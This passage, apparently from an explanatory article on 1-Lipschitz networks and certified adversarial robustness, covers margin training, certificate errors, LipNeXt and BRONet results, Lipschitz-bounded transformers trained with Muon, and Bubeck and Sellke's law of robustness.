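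A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins gives correct but useless certificates, so training has to reward larger margins as well. A common method subtracts an offset of $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ from the correct logit before computing the loss, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance to certify. For $\varepsilon = 72/255$ the offset is 0.4, so an image with a margin of 0.4 is scored as a tie, and training continues to increase its margin. An ordinary network could satisfy this loss by scaling up its weights, but the 1-Lipschitz constraint rules that out, so training has to find a better decision boundary.

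Errors in the calculation can invalidate the proof. Power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early makes the network look smoother than it is. Using the first estimate of 2.15 instead of the true value of 3 makes the certified distance 39% too large, and the same error in three layers makes it 2.7 times as large as it should be. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

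### How much can these networks certify?

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, including BRONet, a leading design from 2025. These are the best results they report for the two designs, with accuracy on unaltered images followed by certified accuracy at three L2 perturbation sizes:

| Images | Network | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
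| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

All of these networks except LipNeXt on ImageNet also trained on artificial images from a generative model. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for a much larger perturbation of 1. It certified 22.4% of images and correctly classified 41.0% of unaltered images. The previous best 1-Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%.

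Limiting amplification doesn't stop a network from fitting its training images too closely, so robust overfitting appears here too. When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without artificial images, quadrupling its number of weights raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

The table doesn't show that these networks are more robust than the adversarially trained ones of Gowal, Pang and their colleagues, which faced L∞ attacks of 8/255. The L2 norm of such an attack can be about four times the largest perturbation in the CIFAR-10 rows. An L2 certificate of 108/255 guarantees robustness to every L∞ attack only up to about 2/255. A fair comparison would test both types of network with the same norm and perturbation size.

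*Randomized smoothing* also offers robustness guarantees, as 1-Lipschitz networks do. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It works with any network, but it needs many passes through the network for each image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists these two methods as the leading current approaches against L2 perturbations.

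### Transformers and the cost of a tight limit

Transformers are harder to limit because standard *attention*, the step that lets each part of the input draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant. The input helps set the weights that attention applies to it, so attention's sensitivity to input changes can grow without limit. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the scaling inside attention, removed layer normalization and limited the weight matrices throughout training.

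They first compared ways of limiting the weights, and found that weight decay works better with some optimisers than with others. *Muon* is an optimiser that gives every weight update a known spectral norm. In each step, the update can add at most $\eta$ to a matrix's spectral norm, and weight decay removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of it. The two balance when

$$\eta = \eta\lambda\|W\|_2, \quad\text{so}\quad \|W\|_2 = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

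Under Muon with $\lambda = 0.1$, weight decay prevents a matrix that starts below a spectral norm of 10 from ever exceeding it. The same decay gives no such limit under AdamW, which does not control the spectral norm of its updates. In 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 images and Shakespeare's text, networks trained with weight decay reached a lower loss with a smaller Lipschitz bound under Muon than under AdamW.

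More selective limits still did better. The *spectral soft cap* changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\tau = \sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$, and then to $\tau + \alpha\tau^3$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 changes by less than 0.001%. On CIFAR-10 with Muon, this cap, a stricter version of it and division by the spectral norm all came within 1 point of weight decay's accuracy, with smaller Lipschitz bounds. The other alternatives came within 4 points.

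Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two simple CIFAR-10 networks that each classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. As the L2 perturbation grew, the network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy. Equal starting accuracy makes this a fairer test than most, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing weight decay, because it compares only one pair of networks and they differ in both optimiser and constraint.

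For language models, the cost was steep. They trained transformers with 145 million weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text:

| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (standard design) | None | 39.4% |

The limits are on a rescaled version of the spectral norm. The third model needed four times as much training text to match the standard one, and a bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to provide a useful guarantee. The true amplification may be far smaller. On a sample of text, the largest value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare had a much lower Lipschitz bound, below 2, and 60% of its predictions were correct. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has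 yet achieved certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Does smoothness need a larger network?

A network that is too small may have no smooth way to fit its training data, whatever penalty one applies. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version of this for models with $p$ adjustable numbers, trained on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model that fits noisy labels must have

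$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting $n$ labels normally takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that means 47 million parameters instead of 60,000. A network with only 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28.

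The theorem has three main conditions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its weights, and the weights are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property, and mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
- The labels contain noise, and the model's squared error on the training data is below the noise level, so it has fitted some of the noise.

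In outline, the proof fixes a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function is almost constant, so it is very unlikely to output +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ adjustable numbers can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions. For a reasonable chance that one of them fits the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the formula.

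Real images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If MNIST images vary in 15 to 150 directions (their effective dimension), Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million weights. In earlier MNIST experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion weights. They call these comparisons highly speculative, partly because the theorem concerns training error and the experiments measured accuracy on new images.

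LipNeXt offers some support for the general idea. With the Lipschitz constant held at 1, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0% at a perturbation of 1. The largest LipNeXt has 2 billion weights, well below the speculative estimate.

The strength of the objection depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker limit of $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary data, so about $n$ adjustable numbers may be enough for some datasets. Switching from squared error to classification weakens the objection less, since *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes work that extends such laws to common classification losses.

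A network can also avoid the problem by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping does this, citing experiments by Rice and colleagues. A penalty strong enough to keep the network from fitting noisy labels would have the same effect, whether it acts on all the weights or only on the largest singular values.
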